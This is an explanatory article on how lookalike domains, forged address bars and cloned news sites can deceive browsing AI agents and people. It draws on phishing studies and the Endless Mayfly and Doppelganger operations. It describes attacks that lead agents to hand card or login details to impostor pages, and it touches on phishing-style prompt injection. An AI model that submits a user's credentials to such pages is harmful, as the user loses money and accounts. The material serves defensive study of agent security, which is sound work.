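# Brand impersonation and lookalike domains as attacks on browsing AI agents

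## What tells a browsing agent whose website it is on?

Brand impersonation means presenting a website or message as the work of a known organisation that had no part in making it. Impostors have mostly targeted human visitors, who might type a password into a copy of a bank's login page or believe a story under a copied newspaper title. Some visitors are now browsing agents, which are AI models that operate a web browser for a user by reading pages and clicking, typing or navigating. Such an agent has to work out for itself whose website it is on. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how agents handle account details, describes this as a security decision that the user delegates along with the task.

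Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill from ExampleCorp, a fictional company whose real site is at example.com. The agent opens a link in an email about the bill and arrives at a convincing page with ExampleCorp's logo and colours, a box for the account number and a card form. But the page's address is https://pay.example-login.test/example.com/bill, and ExampleCorp has never owned example-login.test. (Internet standards reserve example.com and all names ending in .test for illustration and testing.) If the agent fills in the form to pay the bill, the card number goes to whoever does own example-login.test.

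### The parts of an address

The example address contains "example" twice and "example.com" once, but neither connects it to ExampleCorp. The part that matters is the registrable domain, which is the part someone registers and controls. In this address, it is "example-login.test", the last two labels before the first slash after "https://".

| Part | In the example | What an impostor can put there |
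|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | https, with a certificate for the impostor's own domain |
| Subdomain | pay | Any label, including a brand's name |
| Registrable domain | example-login.test | Any name that nobody else holds, so never example.com |
| Path | /example.com/bill | Any text, including a brand's real address |

The *Guidelines for URL Display* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treat the registrable domain as the part of a URL that users usually care about. They describe the subdomain, the path and several smaller components as "completely under the control of the website". An outsider can therefore write almost anything in those parts of their own site's address, but cannot use somebody else's registrable domain.

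WHATWG's *URL Standard*, the specification for web addresses in browsers, defines a registrable domain as a public suffix plus the one label before it. A public suffix is an ending under which separate parties can register names. It may be a single label, such as .com, or more than one, such as .co.uk. Browsers carry a list of these suffixes because neither counting dots nor any other rule of syntax can identify them. The list also includes the domains of some hosting companies, so that each customer's site counts as a separate registrable domain.

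Copies of the list differ between programs, so WHATWG warns against treating the registrable domain as a hard security boundary. It prefers the origin, which web.dev defines as the scheme, host and port together. The origin is stricter, because https://example.com and https://help.example.com are two origins even though ExampleCorp controls both. An agent that trusted only one of them would reject genuine pages at the other. Ahmed and colleagues apply a strict rule in their tests, where only a service's official hostname, over a valid HTTPS connection, counts as authorised to receive its account details.

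### Lookalike names

A lookalike domain is a name someone registered because people would mistake it for another organisation's. Three of the tricks below produce lookalike domains. The misleading subdomain needs no special registration because it works under any domain the impostor already holds.

- **Typosquatting**: registering a misspelling of a known domain, as in exampel.test.
- **Combosquatting**: registering a known brand name with an extra word attached, as in example-login.test.
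- **Homograph**: using different characters that look the same on screen, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a".
- **Misleading subdomain**: putting a brand's name or whole domain in front of an unrelated registrable domain, as in example.com.unrelated.test.

Ahmed and colleagues also test the correct name with the wrong top-level domain, an IP address in place of a domain name, and a page whose brand does not match its host.

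Homographs depend on how software displays a name. Chrome applies rules to names with international characters and shows the suspicious ones in a coded form beginning with "xn--", so that they no longer resemble the brand. This doesn't help with lookalikes made from plain English letters and digits, such as "1" for "l" or "vv" for "w". The form of an agent's input also matters, because two homographs can look identical in a screenshot but are different strings of characters in text.

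A program that extracts the registrable domain and compares it character by character with example.com will reject every name on the list. A program that only searches the address for "example" will accept the combosquatted name and the misleading subdomain. In *ClaimMirage*, a study of how language models judge domain names, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) point out that a reassuring word such as "official" in a name confirms nothing, because whoever chose the name also chose that word.

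To make an exact comparison, the agent also needs to know the service's real addresses, and this is the harder half of the problem. An agent can read "example-login.test" correctly without knowing that ExampleCorp's domain is example.com, or that the company has no second domain for payments. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a membership test, in which each service *b* has a set *A(b)* of destinations authorised to receive its account details, and an agent may submit those details to a destination *d* only if *d* belongs to *A(b)*. The browser can supply *d*, but *A(b)* must come from a source other than the page: the user's saved accounts, an earlier genuine email, a list that the agent's developer maintains, or whatever the model remembers from training.

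### What an HTTPS certificate proves

The "https" in the example address is real. HTTPS is the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that ties an encryption key to a domain name. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities issue certificates.

Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority has to check that the applicant controls the domain. Usually, the authority gives the applicant a random value, the applicant places it somewhere that only the domain's controller can write, such as the domain's entry in the internet's name directory, and the authority looks for it there (Google, 2025). This check stops an attacker from obtaining a certificate for example.com and using it to impersonate the site or intercept its traffic. The industry is due to finish retiring eleven older methods by March 2028, many of which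 relied on emails or phone calls to a listed contact.

The owner of example-login.test can pass this check legitimately, because they control that domain. The resulting certificate proves that the connection is encrypted and that whoever controls the domain is at the other end, but not that the controller is ExampleCorp. Aas (2015) made the same point on behalf of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, writing that a certificate of this type contains no information about a site's reputation, real-world identity or safety. He also argued that authorities are badly placed to police content, since a site can change faster than anyone can revoke its certificate and an attacker whom one authority refuses can apply to another. Let's Encrypt at first checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped in January 2019.

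Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted party to trick someone into giving up secrets or money, moved to HTTPS along with the rest of the web. Krebs on Security (2018) reported figures from the security company PhishLabs showing that 49 percent of phishing sites displayed the browser's HTTPS padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Chrome later dropped the icon. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, only 11 percent of participants in Google's 2021 research understood what it meant. An agent that treats "https" as a sign that a site is honest makes a mistake people have long made.

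Some certificates involve more checking. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's common rules, distinguish certificates where the authority validated only a domain from those where it validated an organisation or an individual. The rules do not count a domain name as information that identifies the holder. A certificate that names a company is therefore better evidence than a padlock, but an agent that receives only a screenshot and an address never sees the certificate.

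HTTPS is still necessary. Without it, someone on the network between the browser and the site can alter the page, so even a correct example.com in the address bar would not prove where the content came from.

### What reaches the agent

A model accesses a website through a surrounding program, the harness, which runs the browser and passes the model some representation of the current page. Harnesses differ a good deal in what they pass on.

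| What the agent receives | Where it comes from | Can the site's owner forge an identity in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of the page area | The site's content, as the browser draws it | Yes, all of it |
| Screenshot of the whole screen | The page plus the browser's own frame | Yes within the page; not in the address bar, which may be cut short or hidden |
| Page text | The site's code | Yes |
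| Accessibility tree | The browser's outline of the page's elements | Yes, because the site supplies the names and labels |
| Address supplied by the browser | The browser's record of the page it has open | Not the registrable domain; the subdomain and path, yes |

Identity cues are things on a page that suggest who made it, such as logos, mastheads, layouts and trust seals. The site's owner controls all of them, and can also draw a fake address bar on the page. Chromium's developers call the boundary between the browser's frame and the page the "line of death". Below it, web content can usually imitate the entire browser interface. An agent that sees only the page area cannot tell a fake address bar from a real one.

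A screenshot of the whole screen is better, since it normally includes the real address bar. The computer-use agents in *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in Salesforce's business software, receive a screenshot of the entire desktop. But browsers do not always show the useful part of the address. Mozilla's *Bug 1598175*, still open in August 2026 after six years, reports that Firefox cuts off the end of a long domain name, so example.com.unrelated.test could appear as "example.com" followed by dots. Stark (2019) drafted wording for the URL Standard under which browsers might show only the registrable domain, to prevent deception through subdomains. Chrome hides the origin in full-screen mode, and on Android phones when the user scrolls down.

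The accessibility tree is easier to misjudge. It is a structured list of what is on the screen, such as headings, buttons and text fields, that operating systems and browsers build for screen readers and other assistive software. Agent developers like it because it is short. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field that took more than 100 lines of page code but only a few lines of the tree. If the tree contains a heading with the text "ExampleCorp", that is because the site's author typed it there. A model might still take it for information the browser has verified, because the browser compiles the tree.

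The remaining evidence is the address recorded by the browser itself. The owner of example-login.test cannot make the browser report that a page came from example.com without a browser flaw or control of example.com. However, the recorded address has to belong to the page the agent is viewing. Chromium's developers describe spoofs that exploit the moment between pages, when the browser shows one page's address with another page's content. A harness that reads the address before a redirect and takes its screenshot afterwards could create the same mismatch without an attacker.

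The people who build the harness decide whether a model gets the current address, the one dependable item. Under Google's documentation for its computer-use model, the developer's software returns a new screenshot and the current address after each action. In the built-in loop of OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, the software returns a screenshot, and OpenAI offers separate browser tools for reading page text and using tabs. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots for its main results because every kind of application can provide them. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) runs the same tasks through two harnesses. One gives a text-based agent the current address and a trimmed accessibility tree at every step, while the agent in the other works from the graphical interface.

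The same model could have an address to check in one product and none in another, so a test result applies to the model and harness together. Ahmed and colleagues give their agents the displayed address, the page text and the form fields, so a missing address cannot explain why all seven models they tested sometimes submitted account details to impostor pages. Software can also check the address for the model, as it does with logins bound to an origin.

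### Impersonation and prompt injection

On the fake ExampleCorp page, the agent pursues its user's goal throughout and receives no unusual instructions. The attacker misrepresents only one fact, the recipient's identity. In prompt injection, by contrast, someone places text in content that an AI reads to try to give it new instructions, such as to abandon the bill and send the user's files elsewhere.

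Impersonation and prompt injection require different defences. A filter that searches pages for injected commands will find none on a faithful copy of a payment form, because the genuine form asks for the same card number in the same way. Checking the address does little against prompt injection, because the injected command may be in a customer review on the real example.com. Chiba and colleagues make a similar distinction between a false claim, such as "official" in a domain name, and a command that tries to change the model's task.

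The two attacks can also overlap. *LoginTrap* (2026) studies phishing-style prompt injection, in which the agent meets a login that its task may not require. The agent has to decide whether it needs to log in at all before it checks whether the address is right. A task involving a bill often requires a login, so a request for a password doesn't suggest an attack, but the same request would be suspicious if the task were to read a public news article.

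Impersonation can work without a form for the agent to fill in. Chromium's guidelines list gaining unearned trust in a site's information, alongside phishing, among the reasons for disguising where a page comes from. An agent that gathers news from a counterfeit newspaper site passes a stranger's text to its user under the newspaper's name, even though it submits no password and loses no money.

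## How do lookalike domains and fake brand sites deceive people?

Researchers who visited lookalike domains in bulk found mostly advertising and a small amount of phishing. But whoever holds such a domain can change what it shows at any time, and experiments show that people are bad at telling a lookalike from the original.

### Misspelled names

*Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes* (Agten, Joosen and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to follow the content of typosquatted sites over time. The researchers took the 500 most popular websites and generated 28,179 names that a single typing error could produce: a missing dot after "www", a dropped letter, two letters swapped, a neighbouring key, or a letter typed twice. A program tried every name daily from April to October 2013. Of these names, 17,172 led to a web page at least once, and 13,526 carried content that the researchers classed as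 malicious on at least one day. Only 23 of the 500 sites had no persistent malicious imitator.

"Malicious" here covers nearly any page that profits from a typing mistake. About half of all the pages showed only advertisements. Another 7 percent forwarded visitors to a legitimate shop with a tag that earned the squatter a commission. Scam pages, which asked for personal details or offered malware, made up 2.4 percent. The sample included three banks with 131 malicious misspellings between them, and Agten and colleagues found no phishing pages for any of the three.

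The researchers warned that any of those names could start hosting one, and some squatters changed their pages often. About 65 percent of the malicious domains kept one type of page for all seven months, but a few switched type as many as 79 times. Some showed the researchers' program a blank page but showed real content to a visitor who appeared to come from another country. One visit to an address is therefore weak evidence of what the next visitor will see.

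A company can defend itself by registering misspellings of its domain first, because the number of single-typo misspellings is finite. The owners of 344 of the 500 sites had not registered any.

### Brand names with a word added

Combosquatting domains cannot all be listed in advance, because an impostor can attach any word to a brand. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) therefore searched almost six years of records from the domain name system, the directory that turns names into network addresses. In 468 billion records, they found 2.7 million domains that contained one of 268 trademarks popular in the United States and were not simple misspellings. This was about 100 times the number of typosquatting domains aimed at the same brands.

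A typosquatter can wait for people to mistype an address. People don't add a hyphen and a whole extra word by accident, so a combosquatter has to put a link in front of them, for instance in an email or on a social network. Kintis and colleagues also found far more certificates in public logs for combosquatting names (691,182) than for typosquatting names (3,011).

The figure of 2.7 million counts names and is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Only 21,173 of them, less than 1 percent, appeared in the researchers' feeds of known abuse. The rest include many unrelated sites whose names happen to contain a trademark, as well as abusive sites that nobody had reported. When the researchers sent automated browsers to 1.3 million of the names, they found 174 live phishing sites, 104 of which imitated either Facebook or iCloud. They also labelled a sample of pages by hand, extended the labels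 to pages that looked similar, and classed about 13 percent as malicious. Of the malicious group, 70 percent were only trading on the brand's reputation, and fewer than 1 percent were phishing.

Almost 60 percent of the abusive domain names stayed in the records for more than 1,000 days, and a fifth appeared on a public blocklist almost 100 days after their first use.

Companies have made the problem worse by using similar domains themselves. PayPal advertised prepaid cards on a separate domain that combined its name with an extra word, the same form that impostors use. Kintis and colleagues urged companies to put such pages under a subdomain or path of their main site instead, because customers who see genuine domains of this form learn to trust any domain that contains the brand name. These genuine domains also make the simplest rule a program could apply, which is to treat a brand name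 plus a word as an impostor, unreliable.

### Brand names in malicious domains in 2026

Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that runs many security scanners on the same item. At least five scanners had flagged each domain as malicious. They excluded 162,129 that were probably legitimate sites that attackers had taken over. Of the remaining 1,357,921, which attackers had presumably registered themselves, 114,034 (8.4 percent) contained a brand name, with 2,569 brands represented. WhatsApp accounted for 19,511 of these, or about one in six, Google for 2,302, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for 2,028.

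Kintis and colleagues' earlier count of 2.7 million included every name with a trademark in it, whatever the site did, while Mashood and Nabeel's count of 114,034 included only names that scanners had flagged. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that combosquatting has declined.

The 8.4 percent figure is also less precise than it looks because of how the two researchers identified brands. They took the label before the ending ("example" in example.com) from each of the 10,000 most popular domains. They dropped ordinary English words and labels shorter than four characters, then searched the malicious domain names for the remaining 7,154 strings.

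This overcounts when a brand's search string appears by chance inside an unrelated word or name. Logitech is second on their list of impersonated brands, with 5,900 domains, but the string they searched for was "logi", which also appears in "technologies" and in "login", a word phishers have good reason to use. Probably few of the 5,900 domains have anything to do with Logitech. Kintis and colleagues had met the same problem, since "bing" is in "plumbing" and "cisco" is in "San Francisco", and they removed such brands by hand. That also excluded Apple, a far more attractive target than most of the brands they kept.

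The method also undercounts. The filter for English words would again drop Apple, and the exact-string search misses any misspelling or homograph that alters the brand's own letters, as most do. The search also misses brand names in subdomains, because the dataset holds only registered domains. The method does not examine page content, so a perfect copy of a bank's site under a random-looking name would not count. The figure is a fair indication of how often attackers put a well-known name into a domain, but a poor indication of how often they impersonate somebody.

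Phishing emails impersonate a wider range of targets. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to label whom each email claimed to represent, after checking its labels against human annotators' labels on a sample. Nearly two thirds of the emails claimed to come from a private company. The researchers counted 47,301 different company names, and the most common, PayPal, accounted for only 8.2 percent of the emails in that group.

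The 100 most common names covered 43.8 percent of the emails that posed as companies. In earlier research that Park and colleagues cite, the top 100 brands covered over 90 percent of phishing web pages. The comparison is only approximate, because one figure counts names in emails and the other counts brands copied on web pages. It still matters to anyone who wants to give a program the real addresses of imitated brands, since a list of 100 would have missed more than half of these emails.

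### Why people believe a copy

In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites, 7 genuine and 12 fake. The participants knew that some were fake and had to judge whether each one was genuine. On average they got 11.6 right, compared with the 9.5 expected from random guessing.

Five of the 22 participants judged sites by the page content alone, and they got the five lowest scores. One of them said of the address bar, "I never look at the letters and numbers up there". The other 17 used the address to varying degrees, and some also looked for "https" or the padlock.

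The most successful fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage, at an address that used "vv" in place of the "w" in "west". Twenty of the 22 participants accepted it, and 17 of them mentioned the page's content as a reason. Two cited an animated bear, which they thought would be hard to copy, although copying a video takes no more effort than copying a logo. Six clicked on a security company's seal, which opened a genuine page on that company's site confirming the real bank's certificate. Any site can link to that page, and only a careful comparison of the real bank's address with the fake site's would have shown that they did not match.

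One person who accepted the copy was a customer of the bank and had expert knowledge of security. He checked the address and recognised the path from the real site, but an impostor can use any path.

The same habits made people reject real sites. Of the participants, 77 percent called a genuine page of the broker E*Trade a fake. The page was built for mobile phones, had a plain design without graphics, and sat on another company's domain. Half also rejected a genuine Capital One login page that was plain and on an outside domain. Judging by design can lead people both to trust fake sites and to reject real ones, and the second mistake is the human version of a false refusal.

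Dhamija and colleagues found no link between participants' scores and their age, education or hours of computer use, but 22 participants are too few to rule one out. Ordinary users would presumably do worse than the participants, who had been told to expect fakes.

Nine years later, *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015) reported a similar test that used an eye tracker. The 21 participants recognised 53 percent of the fake sites and 79 percent of the genuine ones. They spent 85 percent of their viewing time on the page's content. Those who looked longer at the browser's own frame tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.55), although this doesn't prove that looking there helped them.

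The researchers had also registered a domain that misspelled the name of the participants' university, and three of the 21 participants noticed the misspelling. Eight people labelled one of the two sites at that address as phishing and ten labelled the other as phishing, but mostly for bad reasons, such as outdated content on a page identical to the real one. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, averaging 4.25 out of 5.

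### Whether people can read an address

Eye tracking showed that every participant in that experiment looked at the address bar at some point, so failing to look cannot be the whole explanation. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), which tests small puzzles that people must solve before a link opens, separates three things a user has to do: pay attention to the address, understand its structure, and decide whether it leads to the site they expect.

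Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020), in *What is this URL’s Destination?*, tested the second of these without any web page to distract people. They asked 1,929 people online where each of 23 addresses would lead. About a third (32.9 percent) always picked the organisation named in the address, wherever the name appeared. Such a person would expect example.com.unrelated.test to lead to ExampleCorp. Only 8.3 percent could reliably tell a familiar name in the subdomain from the same name in the domain. The heaviest users of technology did only slightly better than the rest.

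In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked 94 people to write down whose site each address led to. Participants correctly identified 93 percent of real addresses but only 40 percent of disguised ones. Bad reading habits probably survive because people who just look for a familiar name are right about nearly every real address, so they get little feedback that the method is wrong. In the same study, 96 percent of participants believed their own abilities and strategies protected them well enough.

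People judge web addresses more accurately when they are given an explanation of them. In *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021) tested how well 153 participants could tell whether addresses were safe. Accuracy was 93 percent with a full report explaining each address, 83 percent with a short summary, and 65 percent with only the domain highlighted, much as some browsers do. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the information people are given, but few users would read a full report before every click.

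### A browser window drawn inside the page

A fake site can deceive even people who check the address bar. Its page can contain a picture of a browser window, with a padlock and the brand's real address at the top and a login form underneath. The browser's own address bar, outside the picture, shows the impostor's domain.

This trick is worse than a lookalike domain in one respect, because the forged address can match the real one exactly, and even someone who reads addresses well will find nothing wrong with it. In the 2006 experiment, a fake PayPal page that simulated the browser's frame and address bar deceived 81 percent of participants, second only to the copied bank. Dhamija and colleagues noted that users can detect a picture of a window by trying to move or resize it, but people rarely have a reason to try.

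Browsers have since made it harder to fool people with a forged address bar. Alsharnouby and colleagues explain that a site could once open a window without the browser's own toolbars, so the forged bar might be the only one in view. By 2015, browsers showed the real address in every pop-up window. The researchers tested a deliberately crude version of the trick. They put a picture of a browser frame showing Amazon's address directly below Chrome's real frame, which showed a different address. Even with both address bars visible, 8 of the 21 participants took the site for genuine. The researchers suspected that people were so used to cluttered toolbars that a second address bar did not seem odd.

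### Which weaknesses an agent should share

A browsing agent can avoid the human habit of ignoring the address, because its harness can give the model the current address at every step. It can also avoid misreading the address, since software, unlike people, can parse one without error, as Reynolds and colleagues point out. If the agent receives only a screenshot of the page, it loses both advantages and any protection from a forged address bar.

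Agents that identify a company by its logo, colours and layout can probably be deceived in the same way as people, because a good copy reproduces all three. Working links to the real site and a seal that opens a genuine page could also mislead them. Giving an agent the page's address is not enough to prevent these mistakes, as tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed.

An agent may also lack information about which address to expect. In the 2006 experiment, the real E*Trade page was on another company's domain. Software would have read that domain correctly but could not have determined from it whether E*Trade had hired that company.

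## How have real news outlets been counterfeited?

Investigators have published detailed accounts of two operations that copied the websites of real news outlets. From 2016 until at least late 2018, Endless Mayfly spread false stories that favoured Iran. Doppelganger, a Russian operation, has copied news sites since 2022 and was active again in October 2026.

### Cloned, invented and openly partisan outlets

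A cloned outlet copies a real outlet's name and design at a lookalike domain. An invented outlet has its own name and design but conceals who runs it. Other sites, including Russian media that the European Union has sanctioned, publish propaganda under their own names. All three can mislead a reader, but checking the address exposes only the clones.

| Type of site | Example | What a correct reading of the address reveals |
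|---|---|---|
| Cloned outlet | A copy of Bild or The Guardian on an outsider's domain | The domain does not belong to the outlet |
| Invented outlet | Recent Reliable News, a brand that Doppelganger's operators created | Nothing wrong, because the domain matches the name on the page |
| Propaganda under its own name | The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of sites | Nothing wrong, because the site is what it appears to be |

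Forgers can also use an outlet's name without building a website. They put a broadcaster's logo and on-screen graphics on a video, sometimes with an imitation of a reporter's voice, and post it on social media. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard counted 906 fake reports in the names of 163 outlets between March 2023 and September 2026. Euronews was impersonated most often, in 82 reports. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850 percent rise over the last year. These figures count individual reports and don't measure the number of cloned websites.

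### Endless Mayfly

The main account of the Iranian case is Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019). The researchers began in April 2017 with one false article posted on Reddit and followed its connections to 135 fake articles, 72 lookalike domains and 11 invented people on Twitter. Most of the domains imitated news outlets, including The Guardian, Haaretz, Bloomberg, The Atlantic and the Belgian newspaper Le Soir. A few imitated other organisations, such as the German government.

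The operators built the copies from the real sites' text and code. A page imitating Harvard's Belfer Center had the same logo, typeface, colours and layout as the original. The domains used misspellings, homographs (characters that look alike), or the correct name with a different ending. Ali Al-Ahmed, a critic of the Saudi government, received the fake Belfer Center article in a private message and grew suspicious because of its language errors and web address.

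Some lookalike domains redirected their front page to the real outlet, so someone who tested a suspicious link by cutting it back to the domain would have arrived at the genuine newspaper. Once an article had spread, the operators usually deleted it and redirected its link to the real outlet too. After the fake Haaretz article disappeared, the Armenian outlet Armen Press alleged that Haaretz had published the story and then deliberately removed it. An agent could make a similar mistake if it took a redirect as proof of common ownership, because anyone can redirect their own domain to an unrelated newspaper.

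The invented people brought in readers by posting links and screenshots on Twitter and by writing to journalists and activists. They also published 160 articles under their own names on 20 other sites, many of which accepted contributions from users. Some of these articles cited the cloned outlets as sources. Checking the address would not have exposed these articles, because they were on real sites such as Medium. A network of pro-Iranian websites also helped bring in readers, and Citizen Lab found 353 pages across 132 domains that mentioned or linked to the fake articles.

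The direct audience appears to have been small. The researchers could see click counts for 44 shortened links, which received 21,686 clicks in total, 76.5 percent of them on just three links. In September 2017, bot-like accounts tweeted a shortened link to a fake Atlantic article 2,716 times, but it drew only 2,560 clicks. These counts exclude visitors who came by other routes and may include clicks by software.

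The operation did more damage when journalists believed it. In June 2017, Reuters reported that six Arab countries had asked FIFA, football's governing body, to strip Qatar of the 2022 World Cup. The source was a fake article attributed to The Local, a Swiss news site. Several outlets, including the real Haaretz, repeated the story before Reuters retracted it. Until the retraction, an agent that checked every address correctly would still have passed on the false story, because it was on Reuters' own website.

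Citizen Lab concluded with "moderate confidence" that the operation was aligned with Iran. Part of the evidence was that 61 of the 118 headlines the researchers could understand mentioned or alluded to Saudi Arabia, Iran's rival. This is weak evidence by itself, since Saudi Arabia has other opponents, and someone could imitate Iranian propaganda to frame Iran. Stronger evidence was the operation's close ties to the network of republishing sites, which the security company FireEye and several platforms had connected to Iran. But the two networks shared no registration details or network addresses, and the researchers never identified the people involved.

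The operators also used a lookalike of Twitter's domain to host malware disguised as Twitter's apps. Citizen Lab found no victims, but the case shows that people who counterfeit news may also use lookalike domains for more conventional attacks.

### Doppelganger's first year

In August 2022, the German outlets T-Online and Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed parts of an operation that had copied news outlets, including both of them. A month later, Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) at EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that investigates disinformation, described the wider campaign in *Doppelganger* and gave it its name. The Swedish foundation Qurium examined the technical side.

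The investigators listed 56 domains that imitated 17 outlets. Eight of the outlets were German and accounted for 46 of the domains, including 13 that imitated Der Spiegel. The other nine outlets included The Guardian, the Daily Mail, Reuters, the Italian agency Ansa and the Ukrainian agency RBC.

On 36 of the 56 domains, the operators kept the outlet's exact name and changed only the ending, as in example.test for example.com. A program that looked for misspellings would have missed all 36. Outlets also can't practically defend themselves by buying the names first, because Alaphilippe and colleagues counted 1,589 available endings, and each can be combined with the correct name or any misspelling of it.

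The clones reproduced the outlets' designs exactly, and other links on the fake Guardian page led to the real newspaper. The operators also made videos that appeared to come from the copied outlets. Many articles, however, contained language errors or traces of machine translation, and some were so exaggerated that they resembled parody.

Some of the forgeries supported each other. A clone of RBC ran a fake opinion poll, and a clone of Bild then used the supposed result in an article and a video. The cloned Bild pages also had polls of their own, whose results were in the page's code before anybody voted and added up to 95 percent. An agent that checks a claim by looking for a second outlet that reports it can be misled if the same people run both sites.

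Only certain full URLs led to the false articles. Anyone who opened the domain alone usually reached the real outlet, as with Endless Mayfly. The operators filtered visitors by country, so someone outside Germany who opened a German article saw a Grimm fairy tale instead. An investigator, a search engine's crawler and an intended reader could see three different things at one domain.

Most of the known readers came through Facebook. The investigators identified at least 12 advertising campaigns there, along with hundreds of pages that the operators had created in bulk, many of which they abandoned after publishing one item. Fake profiles, some with AI-generated faces, posted links in comments on other pages.

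The operation seems to have convinced few people. Most of the reactions came from fake accounts that the operators had paid for, and real users left mocking comments. Alaphilippe and colleagues called the operation sophisticated but "a failure". They based this on Facebook engagement, which only indirectly measures how many people read the cloned pages.

The investigators' evidence pointed to Russia but not to a particular organisation. One operator controlled the domains, some of which came from a Russian registrar. The computers that produced the videos had Russian settings, and one used a time zone that covers part of Siberia. The stories all matched Russian propaganda. The investigators made no formal attribution and said they could not entirely rule out that someone else had staged the operation to implicate Russia.

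### Who runs Doppelganger

Two years later, in September 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains and published an FBI affidavit on the operation. According to the affidavit, three Russian companies, Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog, ran it under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. The affidavit draws on the operators' own meeting notes and project proposals, which are much better evidence of who was responsible than a registrar's nationality or a computer's clock. However, the Justice Department presented the findings as allegations.

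One of the seized domains combined The Washington Post's name with a different ending. CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites* found that only half of the domains seemed to imitate legitimate news or information sources. The rest included invented outlets. The department could invoke trademark law against the copies because they used registered names such as The Washington Post's. It also argued that the payments for both types of site broke money-laundering law, because people under US sanctions had used US-based domains.

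According to the department, the operators attracted readers through influencers, paid social media advertisements (some made with AI tools), and fake profiles of Americans and other non-Russians that posted links in comments. Its announcement gives no audience figures. European Security's *Doppelgänger Strikes Back*, which reproduces a text by the EU's diplomatic service about the European Parliament elections, adds that the operators cloned government websites.

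Recent Reliable News, the best known of the invented outlets, was originally called Reliable Russian News. Alaphilippe and colleagues found that its operators changed the name in spring 2022, removing the one word that told readers where it came from. An invented outlet has no established reputation to copy, so it has to get credibility elsewhere. Cristo (2026) reported in *Revealed* on hacked data showing that the site approached hundreds of Russia-friendly commentators in the West. A real person's name on an article is also an identity cue, and it can be genuine even when the outlet conceals its owner.

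A later journalistic investigation, *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), connects the European part of the operation to Russian Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff.

### New clones in October 2026

The sanctions and seizures did not end the operation. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes new clones of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point. Alethea sells services for detecting such campaigns, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its report gives dates, domains and accounts that others can check.

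Someone registered all three domains on 12 May 2025, two of them seven seconds apart, and left them unused for about 17 months, until weeks before the Israeli election and the US midterms. A filter that flags only newly registered domains would have missed them. The clones carried false bylines from Walla! and the news agency AFP.

Between 7 and 9 October, more than 50 fake accounts on X published posts, many with links to the clones. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts underneath popular but unrelated conversations. The links passed through several intermediate sites before reaching the false article. Alethea estimated that the accounts produced at least 150,000 of these quote-posts. About 38,000 were still visible on 10 October, after X had suspended many accounts. According to Alethea, the posts drew little authentic engagement.

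Alethea attributed the clones to Doppelganger with high confidence, because the posting technique and the chain of redirects matched earlier activity. Doppelganger had also imitated all three outlets before, and for Walla! and Le Point the new domains differed from the 2024 ones only in their endings. But Alethea also notes that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts, redirects and cloned sites, so another group could have bought much of what the operation used. The choice of the same three outlets is harder to explain if another group was responsible, although an imitator could have read about the earlier clones.

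### Whether chatbots have cited the clones

The audits that found chatbots repeating Russian propaganda did not test cloned outlets. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) summarises the best known of them, NewsGuard's audit of March 2025. Sadeghi, who now works at Alethea, co-wrote that audit. It found that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about one of every three responses. The network had 182 known domains and published roughly 3.6 million articles a year, according to the American Sunlight Project, a research group that mapped it.

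That result concerns false claims the network was known to have spread, so it does not estimate how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong. It also does not show that a chatbot confused one outlet with another. The Pravda sites did not pose as Le Monde or The Guardian, and a model can pick up a claim from many low-quality pages without giving weight to any outlet's name.

Two later findings concern outlets that appear under their own names, so the chatbots may have chosen bad sources but did not mistake their identity. *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a Wired report that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok gave users material from Russian-backed media when asked about the invasion of Ukraine. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Euronews, July 2026) reported similar findings.

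The evidence on clones so far shows a risk. Alethea warned that the false articles of October 2026 were already in Google's index, where chatbots, Grok in particular, might find and cite them. NEWSru.co.il's *Alethea* (2026), an Israeli news report on the research, reports that at least 12 of the articles were indexed and that the researchers had not found any AI system citing them. For a search-based chatbot to cite an article, the article has to be findable and rank above the genuine coverage, and nobody has reported how often these articles ranked that high.

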